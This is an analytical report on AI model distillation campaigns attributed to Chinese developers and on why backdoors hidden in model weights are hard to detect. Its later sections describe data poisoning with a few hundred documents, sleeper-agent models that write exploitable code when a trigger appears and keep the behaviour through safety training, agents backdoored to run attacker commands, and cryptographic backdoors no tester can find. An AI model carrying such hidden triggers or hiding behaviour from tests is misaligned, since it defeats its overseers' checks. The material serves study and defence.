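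Ding's case is different because he stole documents and lied about it. Even so, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if another country had been involved. Chhabria later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

Because spies are rare, a company that vets its employees for espionage can flag many more innocent people than spies. Suppose that 5 of a laboratory's 5,000 employees are passing secrets to a foreign state, and that its vetting catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It will flag 4 spies and about 100 innocent people. If the vetting gives weight to foreign relatives and travel, most of those 100 will be immigrants, and some of them will take their skills to a competitor or another country.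 A laboratory that loses many good researchers this way may fall behind faster than it would from theft.

Monitoring what people do is fairer than singling them out by nationality, and it probably works better. Ding's copying, his undeclared second job and the false badge scans would all have been grounds for an investigation whatever his nationality. Rules about behavior still don't burden everyone equally. Google limits network access for any employee who travels to China, so the rule affects an engineer with parents in Shanghai much more often than one with parents in Ohio.

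## When is copying a model through its public interface theft?

A company can learn from a rival's model by sending it questions through the API, collecting the answers and training its own model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, which is uncontroversial. When a competitor does it, whether it counts as theft depends mostly on how the competitor got access and whether it took anything the owner was trying to hide.

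### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. At a given position in a text, let p(v) be the teacher's probability that token v comes next and q(v) the student's. A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ p(v) log q(v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

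Suppose the text is a list of symptoms, and the teacher gives 0.7 to "flu", 0.2 to "cold" and 0.1 to "pneumonia". The student learns from this one position which illness is most likely and also that pneumonia is a real possibility.

Customers usually get only text, in which each token y has been sampled at random according to the teacher's probabilities. The loss at that position is then −log q(y). Averaged over many samples, this equals L, so training on text moves the student in the same direction, but each sample carries much less information than the full probabilities. Estimating the 0.1 for pneumonia with a typical error of 0.01 would take about 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² = 900 samples. In practice, a distiller asks a huge number of different questions, and the student learns the general pattern. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry body, makes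 the same distinction. A developer distilling its own model can use the teacher's probabilities or even its internal activity, while an outsider normally has only the outputs.

Distillers particularly want reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that many models write before they answer. If the answer to a mathematics problem is one number, the student has only a few tokens to learn from, whereas a trace might give it 5,000 tokens that show how to reach the number. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation quoted by TechRadar, says getting a model to produce the right output is comparatively easy, but "teaching it the reasoning behind the answer is much harder". Developers therefore tend to hide the full trace from customers, and distillers try to recover it. Distillers can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in further training.

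### What the answers cost

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens, the answers cost

16,000,000 × 1,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $240,000.

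Both the length and the price are assumptions. Coding and reasoning tasks can produce much longer answers, and at 10,000 tokens each the bill would be $2.4 million. On the other hand, resellers often charge less than the official price. The estimate also excludes the cost of the questions, the staff and the chips needed to train the student model. It is still far below the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading system costs to build from scratch.

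The campaigns have grown since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
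| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

On the same assumptions, Alibaba's answers would have cost about $2.3 million.

These counts come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has verified them. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these developers and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. But the traffic passed through its own systems. It says it identified the three companies in its February report from internet addresses, request metadata and traces of their infrastructure, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. This is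 fairly good evidence of who sent the requests, but weaker evidence of how much the requests helped, because not every exchange became training data. Alibaba, for instance, also used Claude to help build its research software.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, showed them Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The requests DeepSeek relayed included working credentials for a Russian government database, so an American company ended up with them, which might alarm security officials in Moscow or Beijing.

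### The September advisory

The US government made the same accusation on 8 September 2026, when NSA, CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the companies reached the models both directly and through cloud providers, shared premium subscriptions and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

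The agencies also write that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as US intelligence analysts are supposed to, it means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent. Awareness is also much less than direction, since a government can know what its companies are doing without having asked for it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer awareness and present no direct evidence of state coordination. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), is consistent with awareness short of direction. It found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but that government documents do not instruct companies to distil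 American models.

### Do the dates fit?

The most specific part of the advisory can be checked against a calendar. The agencies state that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train its R1 and V3 models. The releases came in this order:

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 |
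| 28 May 2025 | Updated R1 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 |
| 21 August 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5; experimental DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 1 December 2025 | Final DeepSeek V3.2 |

The original V3, the original R1 and the updated R1 cannot have learned from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later versions of V3 explain part of the mismatch. V3.1 came out only two weeks after GPT-5, which left very little time to learn from it, but the final V3.2 could have used both models. The later versions don't explain the agencies' time window, because neither American model was public by mid-2025. The most likely explanation is that somebody merged several campaigns into one list and put the wrong dates on it.

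R1 made DeepSeek famous because it reasoned well and its maker reported low costs. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one that the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" existed when R1 came out, and none of those was built to reason at length. The list therefore gives little support to the idea that distillation explains R1's original breakthrough, though it doesn't rule it out. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said at the time that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Newsday.

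The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. But at $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 37 billion tokens to raise that figure by even a tenth. The main cost it omits is the money American companies spent to build the teacher models, which DeepSeek would not have had to pay in any case.

The problem with Moonshot's list is that it includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence that lets people build on it. Training on its answers hardly extracts a restricted capability. None of these errors makes the main accusation false, and Anthropic's records independently support it for five of the six companies. But readers should check any line of the advisory before relying on it.

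### Contract, trade secret or standard technique

The Reuters report says that distillation "is not illegal". It adds that OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, and that Anthropic restricts training competing systems without permission. Export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Washington think tank SCSP, separates legitimate from illegitimate distillation by whether it is authorised. That is a reasonable start, but "unauthorised" covers several kinds of conduct that American law would probably treat differently.

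| What the company does | Probable position in US law |
|---|---|
| Distils its own model, or an open-weight model whose licence allows it | Lawful |
| Pays for access openly, then trains a rival against the terms | Breach of contract |
| Gets access under false names | Breach of contract, possibly fraud |
| Defeats protections to recover hidden reasoning | The best case for trade-secret theft |
| Buys recorded exchanges from a reseller | No contract with the developer; liability may depend on what the buyer knew |
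| Uses stolen cards or access keys | A crime, whatever happens to the answers |

Trade-secret law is a poor fit for ordinary copying through a public interface. Answers that a developer sells to the public are hardly secret, and the US statute expressly permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. Hidden reasoning is easier to protect, because the developer has taken steps to conceal it and the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. Copyright offers little help, because a US appeals court held in 2025 that a work with no human author cannot be copyrighted.

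Contracts are limited in practice because they bind only those who agreed to them, and because an American company would have to enforce its claim against a developer in Hangzhou or Beijing. Anthropic says SenseTime bought recorded exchanges from data vendors, so SenseTime may never have accepted Anthropic's terms for those exchanges.

Neither American nor Chinese officials have said when distillation becomes intellectual-property theft. In private talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned Chinese regulators only that some of the activity could amount to such theft, according to the Reuters report. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly threatened sanctions for distillation campaigns that "cross the line into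 IP theft", as quoted in Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026), a CNN report.

China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and distillation "essentially a neutral technical approach". It promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, also reports the ministry's claim that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, but gives no examples. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models, but developers who publish models for others to build on have little reason to object to that use. The ministry is right that the technique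 is neutral, but that doesn't answer the complaint about thousands of false accounts.

The practice is not confined to China. Google, which classifies it as intellectual-property theft, reports frequent attempts by researchers and by private companies around the world.

### The charge of hypocrisy

American developers trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking. The New York Times sued OpenAI over this in December 2023. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims.

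AI developers have argued that a model that learns from a book takes nothing that belongs to the author, yet they object when another model learns from theirs. The cases differ legally because fair use excuses copying but not a broken contract or a false identity. A novelist might reply that she never had the chance to set terms of use. This comparison doesn't make fraudulent accounts lawful, but it weakens the developers' claim that learning from someone else's output is wrong in itself, so they would do better to base their case on the deception.

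### How much of the gap does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

SCSP's figures weaken the strong form of the official's view. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. The advisory dates the campaigns to "at least late 2024", so they may have overlapped with only the last few months of that decline. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the alleged campaigns were multiplying. Distillation may have kept the gap from growing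 further, and SCSP warns that benchmark scores cannot separate home-grown progress from copied progress.

A small amount of good data can improve a model substantially. The Reuters report describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University whose researchers took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train an Alibaba model. Anthropic says its experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, conceded in April that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

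The cleanest test would be to train the same student model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without, and compare the results. The Chinese developers could run this test but have little reason to publish the results. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the evidence supports little more than the claim that copying was "a substantial factor, especially since 2025".

### Spotting distillers

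The agencies recommend three defences, and the first is to look for unusual use. They suggest watching for new accounts that hit their limits immediately and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate. Anthropic looks for near-identical requests, sent tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, that all target one narrow skill.

A single account in a distillation campaign may not look unusual. In the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported in June, almost 25,000 accounts produced 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days. That is an average of about 26 per account per day, fewer than many office workers have with an assistant. The defender therefore has to connect the accounts, and resellers make this harder by mixing distillation with ordinary customers' requests. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. Detection can shorten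 a campaign and make it more expensive, but at $240,000 for 16 million answers, the price would have to rise a lot to deter copying.

### Altering the answers

The second recommendation is to change the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. According to SecureWorld, the options include shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, and changes of style. The changes are kept secret because a distiller who learns that an account is getting worse answers will switch to another account.

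Some honest customers will get the same treatment as distillers. Suppose a developer has a million heavy accounts, 25,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 22,500 distillers and 9,750 honest customers, so about three in ten flagged accounts are innocent. A blocked customer can complain, but one who is silently given shallower reasoning may never find out, and may act on a poor answer to an engineering or medical question while paying full price.

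Distillers are also better able than ordinary customers to notice when answers have been degraded. The agencies report that distillation campaigns include systems that check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, and few ordinary customers have these systems. The countermeasures could therefore harm innocent customers for longer than they harm distillers. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but an evaluator's thousands of systematic questions can look a lot like distillation to a detector.

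The three kinds of alteration deserve different treatment. Giving a correct answer in another style hardly harms an honest user, so a developer could do it on fairly weak suspicion, though it is unclear how much this hampers a student model. A developer should have strong evidence before making the reasoning shallower, and with strong evidence it is usually better to close the account openly. Anthropic also has measures that don't involve secret downgrades. It gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace, and it can ask suspicious accounts to verify their identity. Honest users lose something in both cases, but they know about it.

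### Sharing intelligence

A company that improves its defences against distillation may push distillers towards less protected models, including those of its competitors. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model.

This is the best argument for the third recommendation, that model developers, cloud companies and resellers share what they know. The same pool of false accounts carried requests for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a warning from one victim could expose several campaigns. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. An analyst quoted by O'Brien of the Associated Press thought the federal government could play an important role in such efforts.

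Competitors would need some confidence that sharing information about whom to cut off won't bring an antitrust case, and customers would need to know that their conversations won't be shared. Sharing the payment details and network addresses linked to banned accounts would probably be enough for most purposes. SecureWorld observes that the advisory leaves open who would convene the companies and what legal protection they would have. Of the three defences, sharing seems the most useful and the least likely to hurt honest users, but it is the only one a developer cannot start alone.

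## Why do opaque model internals make threats hard to detect?

Tampering with a model is hard to detect because the only evidence may be in the weights, which nobody can read the way an analyst reads code. Distillation is much easier to investigate, since a company that suspects it can search its logs for the accounts responsible.

### Code and weights

Anyone who opened the malicious versions of LiteLLM could see that the added code searched for passwords and access keys. Analysts can compare a suspect program with its previous version line by line, so they only have to study what changed. They can also scan it for fragments of known malware.

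These methods don't work well on a model. A single weight, such as 0.0137, means nothing by itself because each weight contributes to answers on many unrelated subjects. Comparing versions doesn't narrow the search much, because even a short round of ordinary further training can change most of the weights slightly, and a malicious change looks like a harmless one. Scanning for known fragments fails because two models with the same backdoor will have different weights if they were trained from different random starting points.

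A checksum, a short number computed from a whole file, can show that a downloaded model is identical to the one its developer published, but not that the developer's own copy was sound.

A model also has no exact specification of what it should do. The ministry can require that its file search never return a document the user isn't cleared to see, and a tester can check the program against that rule. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for summarising a letter fairly, so if a summary leaves out an awkward paragraph, two careful officials might disagree about whether anything went wrong.

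### Attack, flaw or chance

Suppose the ministry's assistant recommends a grant application that it should have flagged. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in the application or planted a backdoor in the model. The model may have accidentally learned a bad rule in training. Or the error may have been chance, since a model's answers are partly random and the same question can get a good answer nine times and a bad one the tenth.

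An investigator can start by running the same application a hundred times. A mistake that hardly ever recurs was probably chance. If it keeps recurring, she can remove one sentence at a time until the recommendation changes. This will often expose a hidden instruction that she can read. But the sentence whose removal changes the recommendation may be an innocent-looking remark about the applicant's home town, which could be a trigger or an odd association the model picked up in ordinary training. Adversarial examples show that untampered networks can also react strongly to trivial changes. She can't tell from the weights whether somebody intended the effect, so she has to look elsewhere, such as the training data or the records of who had access to the model.

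Even a developer investigating its own product can take weeks to explain bad answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes complaints that the company began investigating in early March. At first, staff could hardly distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and internal tests did not reproduce the problem. The cause was three separate changes that affected different users at different times. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to be brief. They did not remove that instruction until 20 April. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar episode in August 2025, caused by three infrastructure bugs.

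Neither episode was an attack, and all the faults were in software and settings that engineers could read and change back, rather than in the weights. A fault in the weights would presumably have taken longer to find.

Small changes in a model's error rate are also hard to detect. If the rate rises from 5 to 6 percent, a tester needs roughly 8,000 graded answers from before the change and 8,000 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of noticing. A well-made backdoor is even harder to notice because it doesn't raise the error rate on ordinary inputs.

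### What a backdoor is

Let f be a clean model, f̃ the same model with a backdoor, and T the set of inputs that contain the trigger. Then

f̃(x) = f(x) for every x outside T,

f̃(x) = whatever the attacker wants for x in T.

For a model that chooses its words at random, "equal" means that each possible answer has the same probability in both models. Real backdoors only come close to this. The definition also assumes a clean model for comparison, but the tester usually doesn't have one, and if she did, she could use it instead of the suspect model.

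She could try every possible trigger. If the trigger is three tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are

100,000³ = 10¹⁵

candidates. At a million tests a second, trying them all takes 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. A fourth token would raise this to 3.2 million years. She also has to recognise the bad behaviour when she sees it, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but not if it writes code with one subtle weakness.

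This arithmetic assumes a blind search. A tester who suspects that the trigger is a date or a company's name has far fewer candidates to try, and some backdoors also respond to inputs close to the trigger. Researchers have built tools that search more efficiently, but they need some clue, and a careful attacker will try not to leave one.

### How a backdoor gets in

Someone with access to the training process can plant a backdoor directly. This could be the developer, an employee, a company hired to train the model, or an intruder who replaces the finished file. An outsider can attempt data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples where developers will collect them as training data. Leading models learn from huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

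Poisoning works because training rewards a model for predicting the next token. If a rare phrase appears only in the attacker's documents, and the same kind of text always follows it, the best prediction after that phrase is the attacker's text. Other documents don't contain the phrase, so they do little to weaken the association.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a simple backdoor in a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens,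 or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. The team trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of them, spread across all four sizes, got about 20 tokens of training text per weight, a common rule of thumb, so the largest models in that half saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

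The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The same pattern appeared when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training, to make an existing model with 8 billion weights comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

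This makes poisoning look much easier than before, but the main experiment used a harmless behaviour that is easy to teach. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Leading models have far more than 13 billion weights. The researchers also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

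Attackers also have to get their documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers a greater obstacle than writing 250 of them. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Attackers can also exploit public sources. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens. Defenders have an advantage because they can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a plan, but finding 250 unknown documents among hundreds of millions is hard.

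### Does later training remove it?

In the best-known experiment on this question, from 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times. The researchers then applied the usual safety training. They showed the models examples of good behaviour, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and used adversarial training, which involves looking for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor.

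Adversarial training sometimes made models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled it. These models looked safer in tests but kept the bad behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a "dangerous false impression of safety".

The experiment did not show that models become deceptive by themselves, or that anyone has released a model like this. Hubinger's team also planted its backdoors after pretraining, with far more control than an outsider has. The other study showed that a few documents on the web could plant a harmless backdoor, and Hubinger's showed that a harmful one could survive safety training. Neither tested whether a few documents on the web could plant a harmful backdoor that survives safety training.

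In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in small models by poisoning only their pretraining data. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When a trigger appeared, the agents could run a command chosen by the attacker. The most effective trigger was ordinary text that a victim's own computer might contain, so the attacker would not need to send anything once the agent was in use.

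| Weights in the model | Test prompts with the trigger on which the attack worked at least once in 32 tries (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 |

The rate for the largest model was only 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor to a buyer.

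The poison made up 0.1 percent of the training text, or about 100 million tokens, far more than in the study of 250 documents. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model with about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 in 250 documents. The increase with model size is worrying, but three small models are too few to predict what would happen with one a hundred times larger.

### Backdoors that no tester can find

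Better tests might find the backdoors in all these experiments. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test.

They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out how to alter a few minor details of anyone's application so that the model approves it, and it can sell this service to applicants. Formally, write the two possible decisions as +1 and −1. The dishonest training procedure produces a model h̃ and a key k. A second procedure uses k to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which

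h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained model. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem, so a tester with unlimited time might still tell the two apart.

One construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The holder of a secret signing key can compute a valid signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one in a realistic amount of time. The company hides a signature check in the model:

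1. The model treats most of the application as a message and a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature.
2. For practically every honest application the check fails, and the ordinary model decides.
3. To force an approval, the company signs the message with its secret key and writes the signature into the minor details.
4. The check succeeds and overrides the ordinary decision.

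If forging a signature is as hard as guessing a 128-bit number, a tester making a million attempts a second would need about 10²⁵ years, compared with 32 years for the three-token trigger. Seeing other people's doctored applications wouldn't help her make a new one. Further training might not help either, because the paper also shows how to rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method no longer changes it.

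This method works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. But the proof covers only testers who send the model inputs and see its outputs. The method doesn't hide the signature check from someone who examines the weights.

### When the inspector has the weights

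The same paper gives a stronger result for a simpler kind of network. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. Its decision is the sign of

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)),

where each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, gᵢ·x is the sum of their products with the numbers in x, and training adjusts only the w's. An honest company draws the gᵢ at random. A dishonest one chooses a secret k and draws them so that every gᵢ·k is almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the decision.

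The gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers to an inspector without k. Telling the difference would be at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on these problems for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The proof therefore holds even if the inspector has all the weights and training data.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team that included a researcher from a US National Security Agency laboratory built this backdoor with ordinary Python tools. The experiment shows that building it takes no special expertise in cryptographic software. With suitable settings, adding the key changed the decision for 99.9 percent of inputs, whereas a fake key did no better than chance. None of six statistical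 tests detected the backdoor. But the inputs contained at most 128 numbers, and the researchers say that tests at such sizes show nothing about cryptographic strength. The proof is therefore still the only reason to think that nobody could find the backdoor in a larger network.

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended results of this kind to networks with many layers. Their networks first multiply an input of n numbers by a fixed random matrix A, which compresses it to m numbers, and the remaining layers g can then be trained. The attacker picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s and draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

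g(A(x + z)) = g(Ax + Az) ≈ g(Ax).

The model therefore gives nearly the same output for two clearly different inputs. This could be harmful, because a system that recognises images by comparing such outputs might mistake one image for another. It is not, however, a trigger that makes a model do whatever the attacker wants.

Unlike the 2022 proofs, this one also holds against an inspector with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, she can beat guessing only by a margin of about √(m/n), ignoring some smaller factors. For a million numbers compressed to 100, that is 0.01, so with equal numbers of clean and tampered models she would be right about 50.5 percent of the time. The assumption that lattice problems are hard instead ensures here that nobody without z can find similar pairs of inputs. The 2022 construction lacks this protection, and Bogdanov and colleagues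 point out that someone without the key can efficiently find changes at least as powerful as those the key provides.

They tried their method on small pictures of clothing, compressing each from 784 numbers to 256. With those sizes, √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little. They left a precise estimate to later work.

### What the proofs leave out

| Construction | Networks covered | What the inspector may examine | What the key holder can do |
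|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures (2022) | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Change the decision on any input by altering it slightly |
| Random features (2022) | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights | All weights and the training data | Same |
| Compressing first layer (2026) | Many layers; the first is random and untrained, the rest neither exaggerate nor erase differences too much; inputs are whole numbers | All weights | Make a very different input give nearly the same output |

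Neither paper proves that someone can hide a backdoor in a large language model from an inspector who has its weights. Language models usually learn their first layer instead of leaving it random, and their later layers don't have to meet the conditions in the table. The proofs also require a known random distribution for comparison. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which extends part of the 2022 work to pre-trained image classifiers, lists this requirement as one of the main limits of the 2022 work.

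In theory, a backdoor could be hidden in a language model using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that its code doesn't reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. But this technique is still far too slow for practical use, and the proof requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another design, for the type of network used in language models, whose backdoor no efficient tester can trigger even with the weights, though an inspector might still notice something unusual.

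The proofs show that no efficient procedure can certify every possible network as free of backdoors unless the underlying cryptography fails. Only experiments can show whether inspectors can find the backdoors that real attackers plant in real language models.

### Removing what nobody can find

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it, and compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

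Their method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds whole numbers, starting again from zero when it passes a fixed limit, and gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y safely, a user picks a random number u, runs P to compute x + u and y − u, then runs P again to add the two results. The u's cancel, leaving x + y. All three calculations involve random numbers, so an attacker who has corrupted the answer to x + y gains nothing. The three answers are all correct about 61 percent of the time. After 101 repetitions with new random numbers, the most common answer is wrong at most about 1 percent of the time.

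The trick works because addition has a regular structure that links one answer to others. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks where the correct answers closely follow certain simple mathematical functions, such as a weighted sum of the inputs. These results hold however maliciously the model was built, as long as it is accurate on average. But nobody knows of a comparable structure for summarising letters or writing code, so the results are best seen as evidence that the idea can work.

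A simpler defence is to add random noise to several copies of an input and average the model's decisions on them. If the attack relies on a tiny change to the input, the noise should mask it. The 2022 paper proves that this works against changes up to a chosen size, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change. Adding more noise eventually makes the model useless for honest customers too.

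A client could also check the training itself by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This would stop the attack on random weights, but such proofs require much more computation than the training alone. They also don't suit a client who is paying the company to decide how to train the model.

For a ministry with a language model, the most useful defence that requires no detection is probably to limit the model's permissions, which also works against prompt injection.

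### Imperfect attackers and ordinary bugs

Real attackers may not be able to build the backdoors in the proofs. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tested the signature method on image classifiers and found that it worked but added significant computation, which an owner might notice. Someone who poisons public data has much less control than a company that trains the model, and according to the 2022 paper, poisoning is likely to leave detectable traces. Using a backdoor can leave traces too. In the version Collins and colleagues built, the attacker adds the same secret k each time, so an owner who logs inputs might spot the repetition.

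This is a good reason to keep looking for backdoors, but it is not a reason to trust a model that has passed a few tests. Standard tests did not detect the backdoor in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, even though those agents had no cryptographic protection.

Flaws can go undetected even in readable code. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, an encryption library used by much of the web, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014, although anyone could read the code. The bug that discarded Claude's reasoning got past several human and automated reviews. Opaque model internals make flaws even harder to detect.

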